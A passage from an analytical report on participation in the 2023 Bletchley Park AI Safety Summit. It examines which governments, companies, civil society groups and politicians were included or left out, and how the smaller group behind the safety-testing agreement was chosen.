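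By the end of October the programme had grown to 24 events. In its summary, the UK government acknowledged that attendance at Bletchley was limited and said it had sought views from the many others who wanted to contribute. Its partners for the events were the British Standards Institution, the Founders Forum, techUK, the Alan Turing Institute and two national academies, the Royal Society and the British Academy. Ministers attended most of the events, hundreds of people and organisations took part, and more sent questions online. The two academies, techUK and the Turing Institute also had places at the summit, so they could pass on what they had heard.

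The summary of views is broader than the summit's agenda. Participants raised deepfakes, financial crime, job losses in the creative industries and the danger that complicated rules would favour large companies over small ones. Some argued that a purely technical approach would fail because the risks depend on how AI interacts with society. The government did not say who held which view. It warned that a point might reflect many participants or just one, that nobody had to provide evidence, and that it had left some views out. The summary does not mention trade unions, although Camrose had referred to talks with them.

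Officials could learn about risks they had overlooked from events like these, which reached far more people than Bletchley Park could have held. But the events were less useful than attending the summit for challenging the companies. Van Huffelen said that people from charities and research institutes, along with ministers like herself, heard the developers present their safety policies and told them that this was "not good enough". A union official at a workshop in September or October could not challenge the developers in front of 28 governments. The programme was also designed mainly to gather domestic opinion, so it did little for groups from poorer countries.

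### Civil society on the second day

The programme published in October did not mention civil society in its description of Sunak's meeting on 2 November. The UK government stated in the chair's summary that representatives of civil society met with the leaders and AI developers that day.

Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of technology companies, was one of the civil society attendees. *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (Kak, 2023) records what she told the leaders and executives. She argued that a few firms controlled the data, computing power and talent that AI needs, and that the race to build larger models would entrench those firms. She welcomed the movement towards independent testing but called the companies' voluntary agreement fragile. She described herself as "one of woefully few civil society voices in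 the room".

The AI Now Institute put the number at three, apparently referring to the same meeting. Civil society was therefore present on both days, but on the second it had very few of the places and no part in the main result, the safety-testing statement.

### Public events and later summits

Many of the people without a place met elsewhere that week. According to Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest*, Donelan opened the AI Fringe, a series of public talks centred on the British Library, on the Monday. The Citizens hosted a People's AI Summit the same day, and campaigners discussed an alternative agenda for Bletchley at the AI and Society Forum on the Tuesday. Connected by Data brought together 11 members of the public to follow the Fringe and draw up seven recommendations. These events had some contact with the official summit, since Clifford spoke at the Fringe's closing session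 on the Friday, as did people from the Ada Lovelace Institute and Google DeepMind who had been at Bletchley.

Kak told the leaders she hoped for a broader and more diverse group of attendees at the next summits, in South Korea and France. The UK government again listed academia and civil society together for the Seoul summit in May 2024. The Ada Lovelace Institute, the Carnegie Endowment and the Future of Life Institute all returned.

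The dispute at the Paris summit in February 2025 was also about whether governments meant what they said about inclusion. Many people interviewed for Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* saw a tension between politicians' calls for open, inclusive AI in the public interest and their attacks on regulation as red tape. Soon after that summit, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and dropped bias from its work. In the summary of its 24 events before Bletchley, the government had said the institute would examine bias and other social harms that participants had raised.

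## Which governments and companies were chosen

Before the summit, the UK government said it would bring together a small number of countries, companies and other guests "who have already done thinking in this area". It did not say how much prior thinking it required, so outsiders could only infer the criteria from the guest list and officials' later statements.

### Governments by region

Europe and Asia account for 15 of the 27 governments on the UK government's list of confirmed attendees.

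| Region | Entries | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 8 | France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine |
| Asia | 7 | China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Philippines, Republic of Korea, Singapore |
| Middle East | 4 | Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| Africa | 3 | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| North America | 2 | Canada, United States |
| Oceania | 2 | Australia, New Zealand |
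| Latin America | 1 | Brazil |

Six of the eight European governments belong to the EU, and the European Commission was listed separately. Chile attended without being on the list, bringing Latin America's total to two.

ESG Investor's *Inclusivity Key to Minimising AI’s Social Harms* called the developing world's representation "noticeably scant" and pointed out that Central America had no delegates. Sebastián Lehuedé, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, objected to the government calling such a selective meeting global. He argued that AI depends on labour and natural resources in countries that do not build the most advanced models. Residents of Santiago were fighting a planned Google data centre that they expected to use 169 litres of water per second during a severe drought. Workers in Kenya who labelled training data earned less than two dollars an hour.

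Kenya and Chile both attended, so these examples support Lehuedé's criticism of the agenda better than his criticism of the guest list. But he also mentioned that 20 Latin American and Caribbean countries had signed an agreement the week before to speak with a common voice on AI governance, so evidently more governments in the region had thought about AI than the two at the summit.

In *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, Hall and Ray called it remarkable that the summit included Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda and Türkiye. They were less impressed by the non-government guests, who came mostly from Europe and the United States. The organisers had told these guests about their places a month or less before the summit. A British visa took three weeks on average, and many people from poorer countries would have struggled to pay for the trip, so some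 of the imbalance may come from who was able to accept.

Bletchley was broader than many earlier international talks on AI, though not by as much as the word "global" suggested. GovAI's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, written before the summit, noted that many such talks took place in bodies that exclude poorer countries, such as the G7 and the OECD.

The organisers wanted a focused discussion, which explains why the list is short but not why it has eight European governments and three African ones. Mian, the DSIT official, told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee only that the department had judged "which countries are part of the conversation", which is close to circular. Clifford was more open, telling the same hearing that very few companies could afford to train the largest models, all of them in the United States,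 London or China, and that the place of the Global South had come up often at the summit but remained unresolved.

### Leaders who stayed away

Several countries took part without their leaders. Bloomberg's *Sunak’s AI Guest List Risks Falling Short as Leaders Hold Back* (2023) reported on 21 October that the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, and the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, would join President Biden in missing the summit, and that Emmanuel Macron of France and Fumio Kishida of Japan had not yet decided. Giorgia Meloni of Italy was the only G7 leader expected apart from Sunak.

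On 23 October, UKTN reported that Macron was likely to attend, but by the morning of the summit he was unlikely to, according to LBC's *Who is and is not coming to the AI Safety Summit?* (2023). The Independent reported that when journalists asked whether other leaders were snubbing Sunak, his spokesman answered "No, not at all" and declined to discuss invitations in detail.

The United States, Canada, France and Germany all signed the Bletchley Declaration and backed the safety-testing statement the next day. Vice President Kamala Harris represented the United States on the second day. The absence of the four countries' leaders somewhat reduced Sunak's prestige, but it does not seem to have prevented either agreement.

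### Labour and the devolved governments

The Labour opposition complained that it had been neither invited to the summit nor kept informed about it. Alex Davies-Jones, a shadow technology minister, said the government was keeping her party "in the dark", according to PoliticsHome's *Labour "Left In The Dark" On Global AI Safety Summit*. She was getting updates from contacts in the technology industry, universities and charities. Peter Kyle, the shadow science secretary, confirmed that nobody on the opposition front bench had been invited, though many attendees had arranged to meet him separately.

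An opposition party has no obvious claim to a seat at a meeting between governments. But it would have been sensible to brief Labour, because a general election was due by January 2025 and the party might soon inherit the series of summits the government was starting. Limited space did not exclude every politician without a ministerial post. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023) records Ben Everitt, the Conservative MP for Milton Keynes North, telling a Commons debate a week after the summit that he had been there.

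Davies-Jones had also heard that few foreign delegations wanted to come and that Sunak was "begging people to come to his party". This was wrong about governments, since 28 countries attended, but more accurate about their leaders.

The Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments had no places at the summit. Burness Paull, a law firm, wrote that Scotland had asked to attend. Richard Lochhead, the Scottish innovation minister, told Donelan in a letter quoted by The Herald that he and his Welsh and Northern Irish colleagues were disappointed. He accepted that regulating AI was a matter for the UK government, but said its decisions would affect many policy areas that Scotland controls, and that Scottish agencies would probably have to carry out those decisions.

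Scottish National Party MPs raised the omission in the Commons debate. Donelan replied that AI "is not a devolved matter" and that the UK government had represented the people of Scotland. She had also met her Scottish and Welsh counterparts a few days before the summit. Her answer is correct about who speaks for the UK abroad, but it does not address Lochhead's practical point. The UK could have included a devolved minister in its delegation.

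### Testing the rule for companies

Clifford had reserved the business places for companies "building the most powerful models". The table sorts the 40 industry entries by what each was mainly known for in 2023.

| Main activity | Entries | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Developing general-purpose models | 21 | Adept, Aleph Alpha, Alibaba, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Cohere, Databricks, Eleuther AI, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Imbue, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Stability AI, Tencent, xAI |
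| Applying AI in products and services | 7 | Darktrace, Faculty AI, Helsing, Palantir, Salesforce, Samsung Electronics, Sony |
| Designing chips | 3 | ARM, Graphcore, Nvidia |
| Safety research and security testing | 3 | Apollo Research, Conjecture, Trail of Bits |
| Hosting models or supplying data | 2 | Hugging Face, Scale AI |
| Trade bodies and others | 4 | Frontier Model Forum, Omidyar Group, Rise Networks, techUK |

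On a generous reading, 21 of the 40 entries in the category fit the rule. Some of these were well behind the leaders, such as Eleuther AI, a non-profit research group whose open models were much smaller than GPT-4. The other 19 include Palantir, which sells data analysis software to governments and armed forces, and Helsing, a German defence company. Rise Networks, a Nigerian social enterprise that teaches digital skills, is the only African entry.

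Some of the exceptions have possible explanations. The government had said that the summit would also consider certain specialised systems with dangerous abilities, which could cover Helsing's work on weapons and Darktrace's on cybersecurity. Palantir and Salesforce had joined the White House's voluntary commitments on AI safety in September 2023, along with Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI, and the organisers may have drawn on that group. Sony's presence is harder to explain. In the UK government's answer to Parliament on 28 November, Bhatti said the attendees included "wider industry" as well as companies at the frontier. The organisers seem to have used Clifford's rule to decide who had priority, and left room for others.

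An MP asked whether the government had invited BGI Group, a Chinese genomics company, or businesses connected to it. In its answer, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, the government did not say whether it had, but confirmed that it had considered national security when choosing guests. BGI is not on the list.

### The start-ups' complaint

UKTN found that 20 of the 40 industry entries had their headquarters in the United States. It classed 18 of the 34 technology companies as larger, established firms, such as Darktrace, Meta and Google. The other 16 were start-ups and growing young companies, mostly the older and larger of their kind, such as Faculty AI, founded in 2014.

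Some founders who were not invited thought the summit included too few small firms. Victor Botev of Iris.ai, a company in Oslo, said in TNW's *Bedazzled by big tech, the UK’s AI summit is overlooking big issues* (2023) that small firms and open-source developers often come up with new ideas but go unheard on regulation. He exaggerated in describing the guests as mainly world leaders and large technology companies, since academia and civil society had more entries on the attendee list than industry did. The attendees also included open-source developers such as Hugging Face, Eleuther AI, Mistral and Stability AI, which all released models for anyone to download.

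The list included few small businesses that build products on other companies' models. Clifford told MPs that such firms could not afford to train models costing hundreds of millions of dollars, so the developers of those models should bear the burden of safety testing. This is a good reason to exempt small firms from testing, but they still had an interest in what the developers disclosed. Mian acknowledged at the same hearing that a small firm may know too little about the model it uses, and that legal liability can then "end up in the wrong place".

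The creative industries had a similar complaint. Kevin Brennan, a Labour MP, asked Donelan in the Commons why the summit had excluded them when AI posed such a threat to their work. She replied that not everybody could attend a two-day meeting about frontier AI, and that ministers had held several roundtables with the sector beforehand.

### Were the companies shaping their own rules?

Some critics also objected to the influence of the companies that were invited. Hector Zenil, founder of the healthcare start-up Oxford Immune Algorithmics, suspected that chief executives with money in large language models had influenced the summit's focus. Unions and campaigners made a similar charge in their open letter. Hall and Ray also thought that American technology companies were helping to set the agenda, but saw an advantage in their involvement, since rules are unlikely to work without the support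 of the companies that must follow them.

Clifford rejected the charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. Before the summit, he said the aim was not to "pull up the drawbridge" behind the big companies, according to UKTN. Afterwards, he told MPs that anyone building something unusually powerful "should face unusual scrutiny".

This is a convincing reason for inviting the developers, since ministers cannot question a company that is not there. But capture also depends on what the companies agreed to. They accepted that governments should test their next models before release, which was more than British law required of any of them. The agreement was voluntary, though, and Clifford conceded that in theory they could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". Matt Rodda, speaking for Labour in the Commons, asked how the government would bring in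 a new developer that did not want to join. Donelan did not identify a way to do so in her reply.

### The smaller group on 2 November

The second day had its own invitation list. The table compares all attendees with the participants in the UK government's safety-testing statement.

| | List of confirmed attendees | Safety-testing statement |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 27, without the UK | 10: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Republic of Korea, Singapore, United Kingdom, United States |
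| European Union | European Commission | European Union |
| Companies | 40 industry entries | 10: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI |

Apart from the UK, only nine of the 27 listed governments remained. None was from Africa, Latin America or the Middle East. China was missing, and so were all eight countries whose inclusion in the summit Hall and Ray had praised.

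The share of American companies rose to eight of ten. The other two were Google DeepMind, which is based in London, and Mistral, which is French. Clifford, who counted the two Google entries as one, said he started with the seven companies that first made the White House commitments, then added Mistral, for its work on open-source models, and Elon Musk's company. Cohere, Aleph Alpha and Naver were not in the group, although the governments of their home countries, Canada, Germany and South Korea, were.

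Attendance mattered more here than in the opening plenary because the safety-testing statement gave governments a specific role, which the Bletchley Declaration did not. They would help check models developed in their own countries, before and after release. They also planned to work towards common testing methods and standards, and to pass results to other countries where a model would be used, if this was safe and appropriate. A country outside the group would therefore depend on the members' willingness to share results, and might later have to work with standards it had not helped write.

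Clifford defended the selection by saying that the tests were intrusive and called for countries with "aligned values and long-standing security co-operation". He added that Chinese AI companies had no customers outside China and Western ones had none inside it. That second argument explains why China was left out, but not why India, Brazil and Kenya were, since people there could use American models. Security ties are the better explanation, and a reasonable criterion for tests of whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Countries did not need a leading developer of their own, since Australia and Singapore were selected without having a company on the attendee list.

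Clifford said that ministers from all 28 countries were invited to Donelan's parallel session, and that China took a full part in it. The session's main result was support for the international report on the science of AI. The other governments would have a say in the evidence about AI's risks, but not in the plan for testing. The statement did promise to seek cooperation with more countries and to help developing countries build their own capacity for testing.

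The statement says that the companies recognised the importance of working with governments on testing. It does not mention access to their models, although Clifford told MPs that it showed the companies agreeing to provide this. The chair's summary from the UK government is firmer, recording that the companies would support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models.

### Numbers at later summits

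In Seoul in May 2024, the same ten countries and the EU adopted the leaders' statement, the Seoul Declaration. The group of companies grew more, with sixteen signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Cohere, Naver and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. The Paris summit of February 2025 was much larger, with officials and chief executives from 80 countries expected, according to Value the Markets' *Trump's AI ambition and China's DeepSeek overshadow an AI summit in Paris*. That figure combines governments with companies and dates from before the meeting, so it is only roughly comparable to the 28 countries at Bletchley.
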